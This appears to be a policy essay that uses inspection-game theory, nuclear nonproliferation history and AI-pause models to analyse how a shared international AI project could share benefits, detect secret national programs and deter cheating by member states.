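Stafford and Trager describe their bargain as trading one kind of technology for restraint in another, as when nuclear powers offered help with reactors to states that gave up bombs. But their formal model has only one line of research, and the leader shares older discoveries from that same line. A laggard that breaks the deal can use them just as effectively as its own. The bargain can therefore work even when the shared knowledge would help a laggard cheat, but only if the leader stays ahead.

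### How far behind can the laggard be?

In the model, a big lead can make a race easier to prevent. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops doing research even without a deal. If discoveries are worth somewhat more and failures do serious damage, a distant laggard does research for the everyday benefits, and the leader shares knowledge to stop it from causing accidents.

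If ordinary discoveries are worth even more, a big lead can make a race unavoidable. The laggard will do research however far behind it is, and a leader that is safely ahead would rather race than share. Stafford and Trager give an example in which each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, winning the race is worth 1 per period, and losing carries a penalty of 4. A state doing research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative. If only the leader does research, a transformative discovery takes 25 periods on average.

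For some parameter values, the laggard prefers to race when it is one discovery behind, and the leader refuses to share when the laggard is three or more behind. They can then make a deal only when the gap is exactly two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. For other values, a deal is possible at more than one gap.

The effect depends on high stakes. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a deal however far behind it is, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to offer one. The effect also requires that discoveries come quickly enough and that each is unlikely to be the breakthrough. Stafford and Trager found these conditions partly by computation, and present them as sufficient rather than necessary.

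The result poses a problem for a project with one dominant member and many small ones. A country with 2 percent of Forethought's project may be so far behind that the United States has nothing to fear from racing it. In the model, the main remaining reason to share with such a country is that it could do damage by experimenting on its own.

Helping a laggard catch up could also lead it to use a risky technology sooner. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The bargain in *The IAEA Solution* keeps the laggard a fixed distance behind the leader, which a project that trains all its members' researchers together probably could not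 do.

### When one side can't see the other

So far, each state has known exactly what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager drop this assumption for one side at a time.

In their first extension, the laggard can do research in secret while the leader keeps supplying it with discoveries. Using a secret discovery would reveal the research, so the laggard gains nothing from these discoveries until it decides to race openly. A failure also reveals the research and ends the deal, but the leader has no other way to find out. The deal insures a laggard that cheats, because the leader's deliveries keep it from falling further behind if its secret research goes badly.

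For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, and a leader that expects this won't agree to share. For others, the laggard is better off complying even without inspections. This can happen if transformative AI is probably many periods away, or if failures are very likely or very damaging, because the chance of winning then doesn't justify the cost of the research and the extra risk. Sometimes the cost of research alone is enough to deter cheating. Even if secret research could never cause a failure, and so could never be exposed, some laggards would rather use the leader's discoveries than pay for their own research.

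In the extension, Stafford and Trager assume that secret tests fail as often, and as badly, as open ones. They admit that smaller secret tests would probably carry less risk, but expect the laggard to face the same kind of trade-off. They also think large-scale cheating would probably be visible, because it would involve hiring people and acquiring resources.

In the second extension, the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so it can't require the leader to share one discovery for each new one it makes. Instead, the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals. Bad luck can break this deal even when both sides are honest. A leader that goes a long time without a discovery may run out of things to share, and the laggard, unable to tell bad luck from withholding, may raise a false alarm, as an inspector can. Stafford and Trager's computations suggest that a deal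 can still last if ordinary discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately valuable, and each is unlikely to be transformative.

Stafford and Trager state both results as conditions, without numerical cutoffs. Neither extension covers a deal in which neither side can observe the other. Both concern whether a deal could hold. The states might still race, since racing is often an equilibrium for the same parameter values. Both work best when the breakthrough is far away. If the members of a shared project think superintelligence is close, a secret program has a better chance of reaching it before anyone notices.

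### How leakage raises the required share

The inspection game in the running example can include knowledge that a secret program reuses, although it has no research path or milestone. The numbers are all invented. The member's share, s, is 30 percent of a project value, V, of 100, so complying is worth 30. A member that cheats undetected keeps the 30 and gains another 55, which is the breakout gain B (what the secret program adds) minus the program's cost k. A member that is caught forfeits its share and loses 25, which is the wasted cost plus a penalty P. These amounts give the same payoffs as before (C = 30, T = 85 and R = −25), so a 30 percent share is just enough to deter this member if the partners have an even chance of catching it.

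That calculation treats the breakout gain B as fixed, however much the partners share. With leakage, the gain becomes B + λsV, where λ is how much each unit of benefit from the shared project adds to the gain from a covert program.

Suppose the partners give the member one more unit of benefit. Complying is now worth 1 more. Cheating is worth 1 + λ more if the member escapes and nothing more if it is caught, so on average it is worth (1 − p)(1 + λ) more. The extra unit therefore helps to deter cheating only if (1 − p)(1 + λ) is less than 1, which rearranges to

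p > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 0.5, the cutoff is a one-third chance of detection. If the partners would find a secret program only a quarter of the time, each extra unit of shared knowledge adds 1 to the value of complying and 1.125 to the value of cheating, so more sharing makes cheating more tempting.

Above the cutoff, sharing still helps, but by less. At p = 0.5, an extra unit without leakage adds 1 to complying and 0.5 to cheating, a difference of 0.5. With λ = 0.5 it adds 0.75 to cheating, and the difference falls to 0.25. Each unit deters half as much, so the required share doubles from 30 to 60 percent. In general, the member complies if

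sV ≥ [(1 − p)(B − k) − p(P + k)] / [p − λ(1 − p)],

as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. The table gives the smallest share that deters the member in the example.

| Leakage | 40% chance of detection | 50% chance of detection | 60% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| λ = 0.25 | 92% | 40% | 14% |
| λ = 0.5 | No share is enough | 60% | 18% |
| λ = 1 | No share is enough | No share is enough | 35% |

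Shares can't add up to more than 100 percent, so if each member needs 60 percent, the partners can deter only one of them this way. Better detection lowers the required share more when there is leakage. With λ = 0.5, raising the chance of detection from 50 to 60 percent cuts it by more than 40 percentage points, compared with about 18 points when nothing leaks.

The formula probably understates the problem, because it assumes that a caught member loses everything it received. With a 30 percent share and λ = 0.5, the partners need a 56 percent chance of detection to deter a member from cheating. If the member received its 30 units as knowledge and so could keep half their value after being caught, R would rise from −25 to −10 and the partners would need a 64 percent chance. Shared knowledge can also make a secret program smaller and harder to find. If this lowered p from 0.5 to 0.4, no share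 would be enough to deter cheating.

Stafford and Trager's argument supports the opposite conclusion, since a member that receives only money has to trust the leader to keep paying. In the example with p = 0.5, suppose that money doesn't leak at all, but the member thinks there is only a 75 percent chance that the payments will continue. It would then need a promised share of 40 percent instead of 30. That is still less than the 60 percent it would need in knowledge with λ = 0.5, even if it fully trusted the leader to share. Knowledge would deter this member with a smaller share than money only if the member thought the payments were more likely to stop than to continue.

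The partners could also combine money and knowledge. At the same detection rate, 20 units of each would be just enough to deter a member that trusted both promises.

### What happened when states shared nuclear technology

Stafford and Trager use the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as their historical example. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading. States without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between themselves and the states that had them, and several of these objectors were close to being able to build a bomb. The final text of 1968 included a promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses.

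Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, denies that this was a real trade. He argues that when the United States approved the treaty, it had not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and it was willing to help some that did not join. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential in persuading the states that had something to give up. They may be right about why states signed, but a state can sign to get the technology and then use it to build a bomb.

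Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programs and to build bombs, especially if they faced security threats. Even help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann also gives short case studies of India and Pakistan. A guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations adds the example of Iran, which carried out secret plutonium experiments from 1988 to 1992 on fuel pellets irradiated in a research reactor in Tehran.

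Fuhrmann concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof", which in the running example means that leakage is never zero. According to Stafford and Trager, the same study found that states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start weapons programs. Help may therefore have a different effect when it comes with inspections and a promise not to build weapons, although states with no interest in weapons were presumably also the most willing to sign.

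Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, in *Correspondence*. Miller (2017) later challenged it with statistics in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, which followed countries year by year from 1954 to 2000 and compared those with power reactors to those without. In an average year, 0.51 percent of countries with a reactor running or under construction started a weapons program, compared with 0.20 percent of the others. The higher figure is based on only four programs. When Miller counted only countries with a working reactor, their rate was slightly lower than that of the others, 0.17 percent compared with 0.25 percent.

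Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which could explain why some of them sought weapons. Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for such differences, and found no clear effect of nuclear energy in any of them. Seven pointed toward fewer weapons programs among countries with nuclear energy. In one of the other two, which adjusted for wealth and industry, nuclear energy was associated with 40 percent higher odds of seeking weapons, but industrial capacity was associated with odds about seven times as high. Miller acknowledges that weapons programs are so rare that an effect is hard to detect, so the data can't rule out a modest one.

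The two studies measure different things, which weakens this challenge to Fuhrmann. Miller leaves out research reactors and training, while Fuhrmann's data include more than twenty countries that signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller also thinks that testing whether nuclear know-how in general is correlated with weapons would be nearly circular, since a country can't build a bomb without it. Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right if know-how helps a weapons program but a working power industry brings restraints that offset the help.

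Either result could also reflect states' plans rather than the effects of technology. Five of the countries Miller examines began building power reactors only after they had started a weapons program. A state that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian nuclear help, which would make the help look more dangerous than it is.

The first restraint Miller proposes is exposure, because a nuclear power program brings foreign suppliers, visible sites and inspectors. Miller checked this against 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries that were seeking weapons. When a country had a power reactor running or under construction, the assessments underestimated its weapons program 15 percent of the time and overestimated it 48 percent of the time. When it didn't, they underestimated the program 52 percent of the time and overestimated it 15 percent of the time.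 Accuracy was similar in the two groups, at 37 percent and 33 percent. The extra scrutiny seems to have made analysts more suspicious without making them much better informed. In an inspection game, that means a better chance of catching cheats but also more false alarms.

The other restraint is dependence on foreign suppliers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programs, but only twelve made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type. In 1977, most Taiwanese officials discussing American demands thought they had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon supply half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden began its energy program partly to prepare for a bomb, but grew so dependent on American technology that the program became a reason not to build one. Countries seeking weapons also faced American sanctions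 in 29 percent of years if they had an energy program and 9 percent if they didn't.

These restraints have limits, since France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programs. Still, Miller's two restraints suggest looking for benefits that can be withdrawn and that let outsiders see what a state is doing. Reactor fuel meets both conditions because it has to keep coming from abroad, so a state that cheats can lose its supply, and the trade gives outsiders a view of its activities. Training physicists is a weaker restraint because they need no further deliveries once trained, and their work may go unnoticed.

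### What could an AI project share?

AI has no comparable record of aid and cheating, so any ranking of its benefits is a matter of judgment. The ranking below assumes that chips and expertise would be harder for a member to get than money.

| Benefit | Help to a secret program | Can partners withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Small | Yes, future payments |
| Use of models on the project's servers | Small to moderate | Yes, immediately |
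| Safety research | Small to large, depending on the topic | No |
| Model weights | Large, but fades as the project advances | No |
| Training methods | Large and lasting | No |

Sharing revenue could help a state cheat a little, since the state can spend the money on hidden chips. A rich state could buy those chips anyway, so the project's money would add little. But the same payment might let a poorer member afford a secret program for the first time.

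Access to models is the closest equivalent to reactor fuel. Stafford and Trager mention it as another way to compensate a laggard, which could use a technology without learning how it works. A member might still use the models to write code for its secret program, or train its own model on their answers. The partners could limit this by capping and logging each member's use, and inspectors could start by looking into unusual patterns. But access has the same weakness as cash. A member that uses the models without learning to build them falls further behind, and the leader has less and less reason to keep providing access.

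Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A state with a copy of the weights can skip the training run, which needs many chips and is one of the activities inspectors would most want to find. The copy goes out of date as the project moves on, and a state can't learn how to build the next model from the copy alone. Forethought's plan to split encrypted models among the founders would let members benefit from a model without any of them holding a usable copy.

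Training methods are probably the most dangerous thing to share. A method that gets the same performance from fewer chips helps with every later model and lets a secret program be smaller. The partners can't encrypt methods against the researchers who need them, so methods will leak from a project that employs people from every member state, whatever its rules. Plan A allows for this by having developers publish all their research, which leaves control of chips as the main barrier. Publishing methods increases the breakout gain for every state, inside or outside the deal, and the partners can no longer use access to them as a reward or punishment.

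Safety research is the kind of knowledge for which it is hardest to tell whether sharing restrains a rival or helps it cheat. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines the risks that cooperation on safety research could advance AI capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. These risks depend heavily on the topic. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon reveals little about how to build a stronger model, but a technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, including to a secret program.

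Even purely protective research could make cheating easier. In Stafford and Trager's first extension, failures discourage secret research because they harm the laggard and expose the research. A laggard with better safety techniques would have fewer failures, so its secret research would be less risky and harder to notice. The partners would probably want it to have those techniques anyway, since a failure in a secret program would harm them too.

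## How soon must cheating be found?

The detection probability counts only findings that come early enough for a response to matter. Suppose a member of the shared project opens a secret data center in January, and by the end of September it has a system that its partners can't match. Those nine months are the response window, w, the time after cheating starts during which the partners can still respond effectively. If inspectors find the site in August, the member in the running example gets −25. If they find it in November, the member already has the system and gets 85, the same as if it had escaped detection.

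Finding a secret program late therefore does not deter cheating. Inspectors certain to find every secret program in its tenth month would deter this member no more than having no inspectors.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) calls this deadline the critical time. In *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, Krieger and Avenhaus (2018) build it into the payoffs by giving a violator the same reward whether an inspection comes too late or finds nothing. A sharp deadline is a simplification, because a secret program may gain value gradually and the partners could still impose sanctions on a state they caught late, unless its lead had made it too powerful to punish.

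### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA gives its inspectors two goals, explained in its 2022 glossary of safeguards terms. The quantity goal is to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a "significant quantity" of nuclear material over an accounting period, even a little at a time. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

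The timeliness goal concerns abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material all at once. How often inspectors must check depends on the conversion time, the time the state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Oxides and other unirradiated compounds of these | 1 to 3 weeks |
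| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates assume that the state has finished all other preparations, including building the conversion plants, rehearsing the process with substitute materials, and testing the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The IAEA assumes this of every state in its standard criteria, since inspectors can't rule out a conversion plant they don't know about. In recent years the agency has tailored its plans to individual states. It may now set a target for the probability of detecting a diversion within a given period, which combines p and w in one number.

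A shared AI project could set its deadlines in a similar way. Its significant quantity might be the computing capacity needed to train a frontier model, and its conversion time might be the time between diverting chips or model weights and having a dangerous system. Stolen weights would resemble plutonium metal, because a state could use them within days, while chips in a warehouse would be more like natural uranium, which takes longer to convert. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability, so the partners would have to keep lowering the significant quantity and shortening the conversion time.

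### Why the inspector should be unpredictable

Dresher's 1962 game shows that a deadline is a problem for an inspector with few visits. We can divide the year into periods as long as the response window and assume that an inspection catches a secret program only if it happens in the period when the program starts. The member can start at most one program and sees each inspection as it happens. In the running example, compared with complying, the member gains 55 if it cheats successfully and loses 55 if it is caught.

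Suppose there are two periods and one inspection. If the member knows which period the inspector will choose, it cheats in the other and gains the full 55, so the inspector has to choose at random.

Suppose the inspector comes in the first period with probability x. A member that cheats immediately gains 55(1 − x) − 55x on average. A member that waits can see whether the inspector has come. If so, it cheats in the second period and gains 55. If not, the inspector will certainly come in the second period, so the member complies and gains nothing. Waiting therefore gains it 55x on average. The inspector does best by making these two average gains equal, which gives 1 − 2x = x, or x = 1/3. The member then gains 18.3 on average.

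The inspector visits in the second period two thirds of the time because an early visit leaves the member free to cheat afterward. With three periods, it should visit in the first, second or third with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the member gains 27.5.

Von Stengel solves larger games recursively, starting with the last period, which is easy to solve. Each earlier period is then a small game whose payoffs are the values of the games that could follow. For n periods and m inspections, the member in the running example gains 55 times (n − 1 choose m), divided by the sum of (n choose i) for i from 0 to m. "n choose m" is the number of ways to pick m periods out of n.

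| Periods in the year | One inspection | Two inspections | Three inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.3 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 27.5 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 33.0 | 15.0 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 46.5 | 38.3 | 30.4 |

If the response window is only a month, even three well-timed inspections a year leave the member with more than half the gain it would have without inspections.

Von Stengel also lets the member cheat several times, with a different reward each time. For example, a state might steal nuclear material in small amounts and gain the most from the theft that completes a bomb. The inspector usually can't know how many violations it has missed, but its best plan depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. In the three-period game, it should inspect in the first period a quarter of the time, whether the member intends to cheat once or twice. This result holds only if the penalty for each violation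 is proportional to its reward. If training a secret model brings a larger reward than hiding the chips, a project would therefore need to penalize the training more heavily.

If the inspector commits to its plan in advance, the member complies as long as any inspections remain and cheats once they run out. In the two-period game, it cheats a third of the time and is never caught. According to Krieger and Avenhaus, a fixed number of inspections does not deter a violator who knows that number.

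Their alternative is to fix only the expected number of visits. With two periods, the inspector could toss a coin in each to decide whether to visit. It would make one visit on average, but sometimes two and sometimes none. The member would face a 50 percent risk of inspection in each period, which is just enough to deter it in the running example. With twelve periods, the inspector would need an average of six visits a year. Krieger and Avenhaus note that this method may cost more. An agency using it would also need enough staff to handle an unlucky run of visits.

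### When every month counts

Finding cheating late is worthless only if the cheating aims at some decisive step. Avenhaus and Krieger contrast critical-time games with games of "playing for time", in which the violator gains more with each month it escapes detection. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyzes a game of this kind. The inspector can visit once during the year, then makes a thorough check at the end that is certain to find any violation.

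If that visit also never misses, the inspector should come at the end of June. Cheating then lasts six months, whether it starts in January or just after the visit. The inspector loses nothing by publishing the date. If the visit has a 20 percent chance of missing a violation, the inspector should come slightly earlier, after 5.3 months. Cheating then lasts 6.7 months on average in both cases, and the member complies if the penalty is worth more than 6.7 months of gains from cheating.

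A secret program that brings steady economic benefits fits this game fairly well, and a regular schedule of inspections might be enough to deter it. A program that aims to overtake the shared project fits Dresher's game better. The partners won't know which kind of program a member has in mind, so they need some inspections that nobody can predict.

### A response window that shrinks

In the games so far, the response window has a fixed length. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan calculates the window from the time a secret program would need to catch up, and finds that it shrinks as an agreement ages. Gan models a mutual pause, similar to the one in Plan A, rather than a shared project. A leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while they continue safety research, but the follower may secretly keep improving its AI.

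Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at another 4, and expects half of that control if both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances, and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The three payoffs are therefore

C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

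The deterrence threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Gan chose these values for illustration and writes that no evidence guides the choice of values for survival and control.

Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance that a secret program goes w months without a finding is e^(−mw), so the chance of detection within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32 percent, mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032 per month, so a finding can take up to 31 months on average. Monitoring can therefore deter a secret program even if it would usually fail to detect the program within the window.

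This level of monitoring gives little protection if deterrence fails. In the same calculation, a country that tries to break out succeeds 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring. A government that isn't sure it has judged its rival's payoffs correctly might well want that much.

If cheating must be found quickly, the shared project probably couldn't get enough monitoring to deter it, because both countries have to pay for the monitoring. In Gan's example, each country pays 27m for monitoring at a rate of m per month. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, so neither will pay more than 1.5, which limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056 per month. Deterrence requires mw to reach 0.383, where w is the window for finding cheating, in months. At the highest rate the countries will pay for, the window must be at least 6.89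 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the real window is shorter, more monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it loses this source as the gap closes. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause to serve customers and do safety research, and computing capacity doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later therefore has more chips with which to match the same frozen systems of the leader.

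| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Average time to a finding needed to deter | Value of the deal after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the deal is worth less than the 1.0 that each country gets from racing, so neither would agree to continue it. The gap between the two countries' best models is still the same as on the first day, so it is a poor guide to how long the agreement can last.

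### What moves the deadline

The end date depends heavily on the inputs. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The deal never starts |
| Responding to a finding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding to a finding takes two months | 10.9 |
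| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing capacity as the leader | The deal never starts |

With cheaper monitoring, the length of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months. After that point, the leader would restart on schedule before a secret program could catch up. A delay in responding shortens every window by the same amount, so the first month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months.

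A freeze on new chips would keep the catch-up time from shrinking during a pause, because in the model only growth in computing capacity shortens it. The freeze would be a big sacrifice, since the same chips are used to serve customers.

More equal rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing capacity as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months through its own research, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could at least start an agreement. Between countries that are also equal in capability, a secret program is ahead from its first day. No agreement can start between them if a six-month lead is decisive, but one can last 12.4 months if a decisive lead takes twelve months.

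This matters for a shared project because pooling researchers makes its members more alike. A member whose engineers have worked on every part of the project's models relies less on ideas spreading from the leader, and could secretly continue at nearly the same speed if it had the chips.

Gan also assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen systems is decisive, which may not be true. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes them within a year. But if the leader waits out the full 36 months and then restarts, the leader still reaches the most advanced systems first, in month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches those systems first, this follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The model also leaves out false alarms and renegotiation. In the model, racing remains an equilibrium even when cooperation is possible.

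### When is the threat to race believable?

Monitoring deters cheating in this model because a country that finds cheating starts racing again, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. The threat is believable because that country does better by racing than by waiting. Racing gives it a payoff of 1.0. Waiting gives it 0.8 × 1 − 0.2, or 0.6, because it keeps its chance of survival but gives up control.

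The leader's threat to race stops being believable if a race is dangerous enough. In the scenario Gan uses to calculate the catch-up time, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, instead of the 40 percent in the payoffs. Racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2. Waiting is worth at least 0, because one country advancing alone is no more dangerous than two. A leader that discovers cheating would therefore do better to let the follower win, and the follower knows it. No amount of monitoring can deter the follower, because the leader wouldn't race even if it found cheating.

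Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and in the scenario the threat to race becomes believable after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the window for detecting cheating has shrunk so much that monitoring is too expensive. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing for only about four months, and the two countries would need some other reason to keep it during the first six.

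Lower risks don't help much. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause prevents less harm, so the countries will pay less to protect it. Their agreement lasts 0.1 months at the original monitoring cost and 5.3 months at half that cost. For an agreement to last, the danger has to be great enough to justify paying for monitoring, but not so great that the threat to respond stops being believable.

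These results depend on racing being the only response. Partners in a shared project could use other penalties that are less dangerous to carry out.

### If the project keeps advancing

A secret program takes longer to catch up with a shared project if the project keeps advancing. As an invented example, suppose the program starts six months of full-speed progress behind the project and moves at half the project's full speed. If the project pauses, the program catches up in 12 months. If the project moves at a quarter of its full speed, the program closes the gap half as fast and needs 24 months. If the project moves at half speed or more, the program never catches up.

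The right-hand column adds leakage, with the program absorbing 10 percent of the remaining gap each month. Its times come from Gan's formula for a slow-moving leader.

| Speed of the project | Time to catch up without leakage | Time to catch up with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 12 months | 7.9 months |
| A quarter of full speed | 24 months | 12.2 months |
| Half of full speed or more | Never | Never |

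Leakage helps the program catch up with the project faster but can't put it ahead, because once they are level the program has nothing left to absorb. In Gan's calibration, the follower's research is so much slower that a leader could stay ahead by spending 0.86 percent of its computing capacity on improving its models. Growth in computing capacity doesn't change this as long as it benefits both sides equally.

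An advancing project can therefore have a much longer response window than a paused one. In the running example, which requires a 50 percent chance of detection, monitoring must produce a finding every 17 months on average if the window is 12 months, but only every 35 months if it is 24. Short pauses are also safe. In the example without leakage, the project loses a quarter of its lead during a three-month pause and regains it after three months at full speed. The window becomes a problem again if the project stops for a long time.

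This reasoning assumes that the secret program has to get ahead of the project. It might only need to reach a certain level, such as the ability to make a weapon that the partners have agreed not to build. Suppose that level is 12 months of progress beyond where the project is now. Without leakage, the program needs 36 months to get there, whatever the project does. With leakage, it needs about 32 months if the project pauses and about 17 if the project continues at full speed, because the program can use the project's new discoveries. Continued progress then shortens the response window by almost half. The partners could reduce this effect by withholding the methods for their newest models from most members.

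When the project slows down also matters. Gan simulates a leader that limits its risk of catastrophe in each month while the follower races openly. The limit slows the leader most near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, and the follower almost catches up. At the closest point, the leader could stop for only 1.5 months before falling behind. The overall chance of catastrophe is 97 percent, compared with 80 percent if both race at full speed. If the leader instead uses 5 percent of its computing capacity to improve its models and 25 percent for safety throughout, it could always stop for at least 4.5 months without falling behind, and the chance of catastrophe is 41 percent. A secret program would probably be smaller than this follower, but it would still have its best chance of catching up if the project left all its caution until the end.

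### How much of a head start does a cheater get?

The length of the head start also depends on how quickly the other side can respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares two kinds of agreement based on tamper-resistant AI chips. In one, the chips only verify what a state has been computing, and the state can still run anything. In the other, the chips block forbidden work.

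The second kind is less safe than it sounds, because a state that secretly learns to unlock its own chips can race while its rivals' chips are still locked. With verification alone, rivals can restart as soon as they detect a violation, which keeps the head start small.

A simple model shows why this might be enough. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race 1.5, and losing one 0, and that a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating is worthwhile only if 1.5 × 0.9 times the chance of winning is more than 1, so the cheater needs a better than 74 percent chance. Two evenly matched states that start racing at almost the same time would each have a chance of about 50 percent. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 56 percent, which leaves little margin.

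All the states still have large numbers of unrestricted chips and are free to respond at once, so one violation could set off a very fast and dangerous race. The report adds that this danger might make states more reluctant to cheat. Its argument fails if a few hours of forbidden computing could be decisive, which the report calls implausible at present. The argument also depends on rapid detection, which chips can provide only for the work that runs on them. A state with a hidden data center full of ordinary chips could build up a lead until the data center was found.

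Members of a shared project may respond more slowly than the rivals in this model. A country that has sent its best researchers to the project and closed its own laboratories can't restart a national program in a week. It has to rely on the project to respond, and the partners have to decide how. Forethought's plan to split encrypted models among the founders could slow the response further. If the partners wait until cheating is found to debate their response, they will use up part of the window, so they would do better to agree on it when they set up the project.

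## Do penalties deter, and would they be imposed?

So far, a member caught running a secret program has automatically ended up with −25 instead of 30. But the partners have to impose that penalty, and most penalties also hurt the states that impose them. Harsher penalties may also not reduce cheating, because, according to the penalty paradox, they only lead inspectors to inspect less. Experimenters have tested this in the laboratory.

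### Thieves and inspectors in Leipzig

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, had 196 people play an inspection game for money. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe the same design in detail. Participants at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz. Half of them then became inspectors, and the other half could steal from one another. In each of 30 rounds, a thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check one potential thief, and earned 10 for catching a theft. The fine for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the rest. Some sessions began with the low fine and others with the high one, to separate the effect of the fine from the effect of practice.

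The predictions in the table come from the mixed equilibrium, worked out as for Munich's fare dodgers.

| | Fine of 6 points | Fine of 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted inspection rate | 83% | 20% |
| Observed inspection rate | Below the prediction | Above the prediction |
| Predicted theft rate | 50% | 50% |
| Observed theft rate | Above the prediction | Below the prediction |

The higher fine reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced theft, which the theory does not predict, and the effect on theft was stronger. Inspection changed by less than the theory predicts, which could explain why theft fell. Suppose that inspectors check 40 percent of the time under the high fine, instead of the predicted 20 percent. A thief then loses an average of 5 points per theft, so people have good reason to steal less. If inspectors check 60 percent of the time under the low fine,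 instead of the predicted 83 percent, a thief gains an average of 1.4 points per theft.

Rauhut found that people learned slowly in this game. Rauhut and Junker simulated players who misread what others were doing and players who chose partly at random, and concluded that real people do both. In their view, punishment deters because people are less calculating than the theory assumes.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for breaking a rule with bonuses for keeping it. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce cheating and bonuses increase it. The running example shows how bonuses could do so. If the inspector had to pay 3 units to each honest member it visited, those visits would cost it 4 units instead of 1. It would then be willing to inspect only if members cheated about 17 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. In the experiment, fines did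 deter cheating, while the results for bonuses fitted newer behavioral theories better than the standard one. A share of the project's benefits is safer than such a bonus in any case, because a member receives it whether or not an inspector visits.

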